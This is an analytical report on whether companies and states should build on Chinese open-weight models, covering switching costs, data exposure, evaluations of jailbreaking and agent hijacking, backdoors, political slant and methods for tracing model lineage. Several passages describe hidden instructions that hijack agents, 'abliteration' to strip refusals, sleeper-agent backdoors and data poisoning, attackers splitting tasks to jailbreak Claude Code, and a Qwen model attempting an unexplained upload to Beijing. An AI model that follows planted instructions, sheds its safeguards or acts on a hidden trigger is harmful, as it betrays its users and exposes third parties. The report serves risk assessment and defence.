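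Verint, an American company that makes customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how it chose a successor. Verint first rejected many models over bias, privacy, licensing, cost or regional availability. It then dropped OpenAI's two gpt-oss models because they could not reliably produce the required format. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until Verint added examples to the prompt. Otherwise, the prompt written for Claude worked well, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it.

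Verint made Qwen3-32B its main replacement and used Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work with files. It expected equal or better answers at lower cost. An American company replaced a closed American model with an open Chinese one because of an ordinary product retirement. Casey and colleagues report that such retirements force a move about once a year, so customers of hosted models regularly do part of the work of switching, whatever governments do.

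A company that self-hosts a fine-tuned model doesn't have to switch by a provider's retirement date, but it has more to rebuild when it does switch. In Kim's data, applications with fine-tuned models needed a median of 693 new lines of code, although there were only 62 such applications and all had used hosted models. Airbnb mostly fits the self-hosting description. It told congressional investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on US servers, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day.

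The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China claim that replacing Chinese models can take months, and DoorDash provides the best test of that claim. The company estimated that one model embedded in a larger system could take six months to replace, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It said it could end most of its other uses almost immediately. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) counts 25 Chinese model families that had each cost DoorDash at least $5,000 to run.

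The committees are therefore right about the hardest case, but that case is not typical of DoorDash's use. The figures are estimates, and a company under investigation has a reason to say it can switch models easily. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees also warn that removing Chinese models could take several years and cost taxpayers billions, but DoorDash's experience does not support that warning.

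A state can change the base of its national model quickly. TechNode (2025) reported that Singapore's SEA-LION had moved from Meta's models to Qwen3-32B, with technical support from Alibaba and 100 billion tokens of further training on Southeast Asian text. Qwen3 came out in April 2025 and the new SEA-LION in November, so adapting it took seven months at most. Alibaba's help probably made the change easier. Singapore also used Google's Gemma, and *OpenSeal* (2026) describes versions of SEA-LION v4 built on each of the two models. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* used the newer Qwen3.6, and the Nemotron version came later, by September 2026.

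The companies that build on a national model may take much longer to switch. Each has its own adapters, tests and approvals, and a new version of SEA-LION doesn't replace these. They can keep using the old version for a while, but then the state has to maintain two models or stop supporting some of its users.

Other governments face the same problem. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) found 23 government-backed projects outside the United States and China that had built on existing open models. Of the 36 base models named across these projects, 14 were Llama and five were Qwen. Meta has since dropped the Llama name, so the projects built on Llama may have to switch to another model family even if no government forces them to.

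### When the model, cloud and chips come from one country

A spare model is of little use if the adopter has also lost access to the machines needed to run it. AI Singapore trained the Gemma version of SEA-LION v4 on Google's cloud. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that optimisations there raised the amount of data processed per second by up to 23%. Moving the weights to another cloud would mean losing some of those optimisations. For version 4.8, Nvidia supplied the base model, the training software and the chips. Singapore became less dependent on Alibaba for its model but put more of the AI stack under American jurisdiction.

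If Washington restricted every layer, Singapore would need other chips, not just another download of Qwen, and engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. A customer that runs DeepSeek on Huawei's chips in Huawei's cloud would face the same problem if Beijing imposed similar restrictions.

Mixing suppliers limits the damage from losing one but exposes the adopter to more governments. A company in Jakarta that runs Qwen on rented American servers could lose access to new Qwen versions because of a decision in Beijing, or lose the servers because of one in Washington. It would still have a working copy of the model if Beijing cut off new versions, and the right to run that copy elsewhere if Washington cut off the servers.

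### Is the cheaper model worth the risk?

A simple formula combines these costs:

Expected yearly cost of dependence = chance of losing the supplier that year × (cost of switching + losses while switching)

The travel company in the earlier price comparison uses Zhipu's hosted GLM-5.2 for an assistant that generates 500 million tokens a month. At the list prices given there, the company saves $3,600 a year compared with Claude Haiku 4.5, or $123,600 compared with Claude Opus.

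Suppose the company has a 10% chance of losing access in any year. If it lost access, it would need two engineers at $15,000 a month each to switch, and would lose $1,000 for every day without a good assistant. These figures are assumptions, but the switching times are based on Tursio, which took a couple of weeks, and DoorDash, which took six months.

| | Two-week switch | Six-month switch |
|---|---|---|
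| Engineers | $15,000 | $180,000 |
| Losses while switching | $14,000 | $180,000 |
| Total if access ends | $29,000 | $360,000 |
| Expected yearly cost at 10% | $2,900 | $36,000 |
| Chance of loss that cancels the saving over Haiku | 12% | 1% |
| Chance of loss that cancels the saving over Opus | None, since the saving exceeds the total | 34% |

The price of the alternative matters most. If the company would otherwise need Opus, GLM-5.2 is worth the risk even if switching is slow and the chance of losing access is 30% each year. If Haiku would be good enough, the saving is so small that whether GLM-5.2 is worth the risk depends on the switching time. A company that can switch in two weeks gains slightly, while one that needs six months loses ten times what it saves.

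The calculation so far leaves out the risk of losing access to Claude, which the order of June 2026 showed can happen. The formula should therefore use only the extra risk of choosing Zhipu over Anthropic. If the two suppliers are equally likely to cut the company off, and switching costs the same, the risks cancel out and the company keeps the whole saving.

Self-hosting changes the result more than a better estimate of political risk would, because the company can keep using the old model while engineers prepare a new one. The main exception is a ban by the company's own government, which could set a deadline for removing the old model.

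For a state, the formula has to include everyone who builds on the national model, so changing the model's base becomes more expensive as the model becomes more widely used. If 50 companies each needed the six-month switch, their engineers alone would cost $9 million, while the computing to retrain a model like the larger SEA-LION would cost about $35,000.

### Keeping an exit open

A company needs to know which models it uses before it can replace them. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) recommends an inventory of base models, fine-tuned versions and adapters that lists the source, licence, location and owner of each. It also recommends file hashes, which show whether a file has changed.

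A company that archives a model's weights will not have to stop using the model suddenly, if it also keeps the tokenizer, settings and software needed to run it. The training examples are just as important, because without them the company could not easily fine-tune a replacement.

An archived model still falls behind. Its knowledge ends with its training data, and its owner has to find and correct any faults. Fine-tuning can add recent facts, but it rarely gives an old model the general ability of a new one. When Verint compared Claude 3 Haiku with nine possible replacements, six gave clearly more correct answers on both tests. A company that kept Haiku would have offered a poorer service than competitors that switched, even though Haiku itself had not become worse.

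Switching is faster if a company has already tested a substitute. A company using GLM-5.2 could consider Beam, an open-weight model from the American startup Reflection. The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings* (2026) describes the two as comparable on advanced reasoning tests. The company would still have to test Beam on its own work, and repeat the test whenever either model changed. Tursio, whose product runs thousands of queries a day, built its test set from only 110 questions drawn from hundreds of customers' workloads.

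Common interfaces let a program send the same request to several models, but they help less than their popularity suggests. Kim concludes that having one already in place makes the repair smaller. The raw figures do not clearly show this, since programs with a common interface needed a median of 20 new lines and those without one needed eight, perhaps because the programs with an interface were more complex. Programmers who had one also made their changes only slightly more promptly, with 70% of changes coming after the shutdown, compared with 72% in programs without one.

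## Does a model's origin make it unsafe or politically biased?

A company that can switch models quickly still has to decide whether the one it uses today is safe. Warnings about Chinese models usually concern one of four risks. The Chinese government might obtain users' data. The model might have weak safeguards, so that people can prompt it to cause harm. The developer might have hidden harmful behaviour in the weights. The model might repeat the Chinese government's political line. Chinese origin matters much more for some of these risks than for others.

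### Does users' data reach the supplier state?

The answer depends on who runs the model. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores data from users of its app and website on servers in China. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes the app as siphoning data back to China. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to an affiliate of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

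Chinese law obliges companies to support intelligence work, and a foreign customer would have little chance of finding out if officials asked for its data. A company that sends data to DeepSeek's servers should assume that the Chinese government can get it, although none of this proves that officials have read anyone's prompts.

American services expose customers in similar ways, though with more legal protection. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company over copyright wanted them as evidence. Hosted services in both countries have also leaked data by accident. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories. In 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

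Self-hosting removes this risk almost entirely, whatever the model's origin, but the downloaded files can contain malicious code. Files in an older format for weights can run programs when someone opens them, and some models come with extra code that the user must agree to run. In 2024 the security firm JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. A careful company therefore downloads from the developer's official page, chooses a format that holds only numbers and reads any extra code. It can also run the model on a machine without internet access, which would stop any malicious code from sending data out.

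### How well do Chinese models resist misuse?

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and in a hosted service they usually add separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights gets the refusal training but not the filters.

Attackers try to get past these protections in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. In agent hijacking, a third party hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, a website or code. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats hijacking as a growing risk for AI agents in general. For most adopters, it is also a more serious problem than jailbreaking. If a travel company's assistant can read attachments and send emails, a customer could send it a document with a hidden instruction to forward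 other people's bookings.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published the most detailed tests of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on leading American models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

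These gaps are large, but what they mean depends on what was compared. Eric Hartford, an American developer who publishes versions of open models with refusals removed, objected at the time that the agency was presenting ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national security threat. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives some support to his objection. The evaluators used the American models through their developers' services, with the developers' filters on, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on their own servers without filters. CAISI explains that a company hosting the models itself would run them this way, and notes that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results.

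The comparison is fair for a company choosing between renting Claude and self-hosting GLM, but it does not isolate the effect of Chinese origin, because the American models also had a second layer of protection. A better test of origin would compare Chinese and American open-weight models, with no filters on either. The 2025 evaluation included gpt-oss, which is open-weight. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models complied with harmful requests in 5% to 12% of tests. If gpt-oss was within that range, openness cannot explain the difference, and DeepSeek probably put less work into teaching its models to refuse.

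The hijacking result is also hard to interpret because it is a ratio. A model that is hijacked 12 times as often as another could have a failure rate of 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%. A company deciding whether to let an agent send emails needs the actual failure rate.

Politics is another reason for caution, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". However, CAISI has also published findings that do not support this argument. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than its American reference model on five of seven benchmarks. The 2026 evaluation covered only ability and cost, so it did not update the 94% figure, which describes a 2025 model and may not hold for the DeepSeek models companies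 use now.

### Newer models and stripped safeguards

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models. CAISI tested the model in a simulated office, hiding instructions for four malicious tasks in its emails, calendar events and documents. The evaluators tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. They then used a program that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones. A Chinese developer can evidently train a model to resist hijacking, so the DeepSeek models' weakness was not an inevitable result of their origin.

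GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. CAISI gave it 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as writing tools for a cyberattack, and the model refused most of them even when the evaluators used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when they asked it to work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The difference was that these tasks did not mention a victim. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

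Kimi K3 behaved similarly on hacking. In joint tests with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

Zhipu recognised the danger of its next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) still got past those controls with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and they tested Claude with its safeguards in place, so their comparison has the same limitation as CAISI's. Their finding about GLM-5.3 is consistent with what CAISI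 found for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Better training would help against casual misuse, but anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals. Researchers showed in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the models answered harmful requests and lost little of their general ability. The 13 included Chinese models, such as Qwen, and American ones, such as Llama. Programmers call the technique "abliteration" and publish models altered with it. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China put the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing. An equally capable American open-weight model would be vulnerable to the same method.

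An adopter can make up for some of these weaknesses by adding its own filters to a self-hosted model, limiting which tools the model may use, and requiring a person to approve payments or outgoing messages. These measures are worth taking with any model, because even the best closed models can be hijacked, but they are more important when the model is weaker.

### Could a developer hide something in the weights?

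A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model could write sound code unless the user mentions a certain ministry. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they included the trigger, and the backdoor would work even if the developer had no connection to the user's machine.

Research has shown that such backdoors are possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. One method, which trained the models on inputs that provoked the bad behaviour, taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect. A company therefore can't count on removing a backdoor by fine-tuning a foreign model on its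 own customer data.

An outsider can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, putting specially written documents where a developer is likely to collect them. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 such documents were enough to make models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. The number of documents needed hardly grew with model size. Gibberish does little harm, and the experiment did not establish that more dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant. But the finding applies to developers everywhere, since American and Chinese companies both train on text from the open web.

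Detection works best when investigators know what they are looking for. Anthropic's researchers could identify sabotaged models almost perfectly by reading the models' internal values, but they had planted the backdoors themselves. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that searches for triggers without knowing them in advance. It works best when a trigger always produces the same output, which a backdoor that made code slightly less secure would not do. It also needs the weights, so outsiders can use it on Qwen but not on GPT or Claude, an advantage that critics of open-weight models rarely mention. Nobody can try every input, so no test can prove that a model has no backdoor.

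As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a released Chinese model contains a deliberate backdoor. The House committees state only that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Their report has a classified annex, so officials may have evidence that the public cannot assess.

In October, Cohere reported that a Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. The incident looks more suspicious than most, but it does not show that anyone planted the behaviour. A model that learned to use tools from examples involving its developer's own servers might try to use those servers elsewhere. Whatever the cause, the incident is a good reason to control an agent's network access.

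### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence of hidden behaviour in a Chinese model comes from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment with 50 coding tasks, such as building a web page or connecting to a database. The researchers added irrelevant details to the instructions, such as that the customer was a financial institution based in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They tried 121 combinations of these details with each task and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the original R1 weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

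Without added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases, close to the 16% rate of one Western open-source model in the same study, according to Lawfare. When the instructions described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike also found significant increases when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

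In one test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group with a sign-up form and an administration panel, but left out any check on who was logged in. Anyone could have opened the panel and read the members' data. The researchers repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. A football fan club's website also had flaws, but much less serious ones.

The effect is real but modest. The model gave 250 answers for each combination of details. At the normal rate, about 48 would have contained vulnerable code, but 68 did for the Tibetan control system. A difference of 20 could occur by chance somewhere among 121 combinations, so the similar effects for several subjects Beijing considers sensitive are stronger evidence than the Tibetan figure.

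The grading adds some uncertainty because another language model scored the code. When CrowdStrike checked that model against a human expert on 85 answers, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes would affect both groups of answers about equally, but mistakes would matter more if the political terms also influenced the grading model.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its models to treat certain subjects negatively. As a side effect of that training, R1 may have learned to associate the word "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and then written worse code when the word appeared. Other researchers have found a similar effect, which they call emergent misalignment, where a model trained to behave badly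 in one narrow way sometimes starts to behave badly in unrelated ways.

The effect is more likely to be accidental than deliberate. A saboteur would probably have wanted a more reliable effect, since R1 usually wrote acceptable code even for the Tibetan customer, and the increase in security flaws was too small to give anyone dependable access to a particular system. Even if the effect is accidental, a Uyghur organisation that uses the model to build its website still faces the added risk.

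R1's refusals look more like the result of deliberate training. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, but its answer was a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

CrowdStrike got similar results from DeepSeek's distilled, Llama-based version of R1, and the bias was often stronger there. Distillation can therefore pass this bias to a model built on an American base. A company that checks only where its base model came from would miss it.

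### Censorship and state narratives

Chinese models show a political slant towards Beijing, and its strength depends on the language. In late 2025 CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A Mexican or Egyptian company would therefore encounter much less of this bias than one serving Chinese speakers in Malaysia. The test did not cover languages such as Indonesian or Swahili.

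CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek used a smaller set of questions, so its scores are not directly comparable. TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek's models repeated party talking points in 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. In its summary of the same evaluation, NIST emphasises that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones. Both are accurate, but the percentages show that most answers contained no such narrative, even on questions chosen to elicit them.

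Some of the bias may come from the training text. Censors have removed a great deal from the Chinese-language internet, so any model that learns from it will absorb some of the official view. But the training text cannot explain all of the bias. In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them, while the American models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models were also more evasive than the American ones in English, where Chinese censors have had much less influence over the training text. This suggests that their developers deliberately trained them to avoid such questions.

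Ordinary fine-tuning probably leaves the slant in place, because training on a few thousand questions about bank accounts does little to change a model's answers about Taiwan. Training aimed at the slant works better. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity trained R1 further on subjects that China censors and released the result as R1 1776. Researchers later found that a smaller version mostly answered freely, but when they tested a copy with its weights compressed to save memory, some answers in line with the party's views came back. A company that removes censorship from a model should therefore test the exact version it plans to run.

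CAISI's test covers only Beijing's narratives, so a low score does not show that an American model is neutral. Researchers at Ghent University asked models from several countries to describe well-known political figures and compared how favourable the descriptions were. Chinese and Western models differed in ways that matched the values prominent in their home regions, but American models also differed from one another. The study included the French developer Mistral, though there is far less research on the politics of European models than on Chinese or American ones.

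The Chinese and US governments influence models in different ways. China's rules on political content apply to AI services offered to the public in China, but if a developer trains one set of weights for all markets, users abroad also get a model shaped by those rules. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only models that meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. This gives developers a financial reason to please the government, but the order doesn't restrict what they sell to other customers.

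A hosted model's political bias can also change overnight. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's hidden instructions. A self-hosted copy of R1 is more biased on Chinese subjects than Grok will probably ever be, but its owner can measure that bias once, knowing that DeepSeek cannot change it.

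How much this matters depends on the product. A hotel's booking assistant will rarely discuss Tibet, but a school tutor, a news summary service or a ministry's research tool could mislead many people before anyone noticed. A national model could spread the same slant to every product built on it.

### The South Korean bank breaches

In the most serious recent case involving Chinese models, attackers used the models, and the victims did not need to have adopted them to be harmed. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into South Korean financial institutions. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, counts at least seven institutions and 68,000 people whose data was exposed. Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, reports about 25,000 affected customers at Shinhan Bank, 119 at KB Kookmin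 Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese tool that uses AI to search for weaknesses in a network and plan a way in. Security professionals use such tools to test their clients' defences. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's conclusion that the attacker combined ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, partly through Anthropic's coding program Claude Code. The attack therefore relied on both American and Chinese technology.

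CrowdStrike believes the hacker speaks Chinese and may have been motivated by money, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Neither point connects the attack to the Chinese government. In early October, the police were still trying to find out whether one person or an organised group was responsible.

The breaches, which the House committees call an early warning about Chinese models, show what attackers can now do. They are very little help to a bank deciding whether to use Qwen in its own customer service, because nothing in these accounts suggests that the banks were running the models involved. A bank that removed every Chinese model from its systems would have been just as exposed to this attacker.

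Hackers have used closed American models as well. In 2025 a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic, the operators jailbroke Claude by splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and hiding their purpose. Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts. Zhipu could not have done the same if the hackers had downloaded GLM-5.3 and run it themselves.

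Attackers now wait less time to get such abilities in a form nobody can switch off. UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Chinese developers are responsible for much of this change because they publish the strongest open models. In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. But Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. After the breaches, South Korean regulators considered loosening the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks could use more AI in their defences.

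### Which risks come from a model's origin?

An American open-weight model is a useful comparison, because it shares the openness of a Chinese one but not its origin:

| Risk | Main cause | Would an American open-weight model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government obtains users' data | Hosting by a company under that government's laws | Not if the user hosts it |
| Users can easily jailbreak or hijack the model | How well the developer trained it | Depends on the model |
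| Attackers remove its refusals | Published weights | Yes |
| Attackers use it beyond the developer's control | Published weights and strong abilities | Yes, if it is capable enough |
| A backdoor | Access to the training process or data | Possibly |
| Answers that follow Beijing's line | Chinese rules and training text | Rarely, unless it learned from a Chinese model |

Researchers have clearly traced a difference to Chinese origin for only one of these risks, political content. The insecure code that CrowdStrike found is probably a side effect of the training that causes the political difference.

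Backdoors are harder to classify. Any developer could plant one, but the Chinese government has more power to make a company do so and keep quiet about it, and it has a motive to spy on other states. Even without a known example, those are reasons to suspect a model from China more than one from an ally. They matter a lot to a defence ministry, which foreign intelligence services already target and where a single hidden trigger could do enormous damage. A travel company is much more likely to have its assistant hijacked into forwarding customers' bookings than to be harmed by a backdoor, and it can test for that weakness before it chooses a model.

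## Can anyone tell which model a product was built on?

A customer can test a model for hijacking without knowing who made it. A government that wants to keep a rival's models out of certain products must first find out which products use them. This is harder, because outsiders can't inspect the files of a renamed derivative behind an API.

### How a developer identified Composer 2

On 19 March 2026 the American company Cursor, then legally called Anysphere, released Composer 2, a model for programmers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) attributed the model's quality to the company's "first continued pretraining run", meaning further general training of an existing model, but did not name that existing model. Willison's *Composer* (2025) had found the same omission in the announcement of Cursor's first model.

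A developer known as Fynn found the answer within hours by routing the Cursor program's internet traffic through a tool that displayed each request. According to VentureBeat, one field contained the label "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part refers to Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released in January, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model, and it quickly did the same for this one.

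According to cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, then compared tokenizers and found Composer 2's identical to Kimi's. Du publicly asked why Cursor was not respecting the licence or paying fees. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention this "a miss". The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and says Cursor chose it partly by testing candidate models on its own code.

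Kimi K2.5's licence, like K2's, requires large commercial products to credit the model. A reader quotes the licence in the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. It says these products must "prominently display" the model's name even if they use only a derivative. Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue exceeded $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month. That is well above the licence's $20 million threshold, so Cursor had to credit the model unless it had agreed other terms. It may have agreed such terms, because in a statement that Willison reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor used Kimi through the American host Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". The terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cursor broke the licence at launch.

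Fynn identified the model because Cursor had left a revealing label in its traffic. If Cursor had renamed the model, outsiders would have had only the tokenizer as evidence.

### The dispute over South Korea's national models

In South Korea, the argument was about whether supposedly domestic models contained Chinese parts. The government was running a contest that gave five teams chips and data to build national models. Entrants had to train their models "from scratch", starting from random weights.

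On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its entry, Solar Open 100B, from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Ko had compared the models' LayerNorm parameters, small sets of weights that rescale the numbers passing through a model. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports a similarity of 96.8% in certain sections. On 2 January Upstage held a public session in Seoul and disclosed its model's training record.

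The figure was much weaker evidence than it sounded. Developers usually set every LayerNorm weight to 1 before training, and the weights often stay fairly close together. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two lists of numbers, is high whenever all the numbers are near 1. If the weights in two unrelated models average 1 and typically differ from that by 0.2, the expected similarity is about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2²), or 96%.

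Ko later found that the two models' token embeddings, the weights that represent each token, also had similar distributions. But according to Asia Business Daily, he attributed this to their nearly identical structure and training code, and complained that Upstage should have disclosed where the code came from. The dispute ended within a week with a public apology and technical verification (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*). Upstage passed the first round, and the science ministry's experts treated its failure to credit sources properly as an ethical shortcoming.

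Naver Cloud, another entrant, did reuse Chinese weights. Venture Square identifies them as the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, the part that turns images into numbers a language model can process. Naver had disclosed the reuse in its own technical report, so the ministry did not need a forensic test to establish it. Naver argued that it had developed the reasoning parts of the model on its own and could replace the encoder, but the ministry still eliminated the company on 15 January.

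The ministry's explanation left the standard unclear. In a briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said a team must start from its own initial weights, but he also stressed that Naver had left the encoder "frozen", without training it further. Digital Today, however, reports that Naver had fine-tuned some of the weights. Fine-tuning the encoder would still break a rule that teams must start from their own weights, but it might partly satisfy a rule that they must do their own training. Ryu promised to make the standard more specific in later rounds by scoring teams on how much of the training they did themselves.

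### Comparing designs and tokenizers

The easiest check is to compare designs. Open-weight models come with a configuration file that lists details such as the number of layers, their width and the vocabulary size. A match means one developer may have copied another's design, which is common and usually legal. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3 but trained its own weights. The case of Upstage's model and Zhipu's was similar.

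A tokenizer is more distinctive, because it numbers many thousands of text fragments in a particular order. Outsiders can sometimes check a hosted model's tokenizer too, by sending it unusual strings and comparing the number of tokens billed with the number a known tokenizer produces. But anyone can copy a tokenizer into a model trained from scratch, and a determined developer can replace the one that came with a base model. A match is a good reason to ask for the weights, but it does not prove that one model was built on the other.

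### A permutation test for the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for whether two models started from separate random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results feed into the next step. The test relies on the order of these units being arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's answers exactly the same.

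Two developers who start from different random weights have no reason to end up with similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning changes each unit somewhat but leaves it in place. The order of the units therefore preserves evidence of descent, and an auditor can look for it as follows:

1. Score how similar model A's weights are to model B's, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random, and score the shuffled copy against B.
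3. Repeat the second step until there are T shuffled copies.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the real A, and call this number k.

The p-value is then:

p = (k + 1) ÷ (T + 1)

If the models are independent, the real A is one more random ordering, so its score is equally likely to take any rank. A low p-value means its score would rarely rank so high by chance.

Suppose an auditor tests whether a company's model is connected to Qwen3, using the model and 99 shuffled copies of it. The model scores 0.92 and no copy scores above 0.03, so k is 0 and p is 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01. A second company's model scores 0.01, and 37 of its shuffled copies score at least as high. Its p-value is 38 ÷ 100, or 0.38, which gives no reason to suspect a connection.

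The auditor's cutoff sets the rate of false alarms. With a cutoff of 0.01, the test wrongly flags about one in 100 independent models, so a regulator that screened 2,000 unrelated products would accuse about 20 innocent companies. More shuffles allow a stricter cutoff. With 9,999 shuffled copies, the p-value can be as low as 0.0001. Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster method that pairs each unit in A with the most similar one in B and checks whether the pairs occupy the same positions. When they combined the results from all layers, related models had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

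The researchers tried their tests on 21 models with the same architecture, which made 210 pairs, and detected all 69 related pairs. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, to see whether similar training would cause false alarms. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027. An auditor using the common cutoff of 0.05 would have wrongly flagged that result, but one such error in 16 tests is about what chance predicts.

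### What fine-tuning, merging and distillation hide

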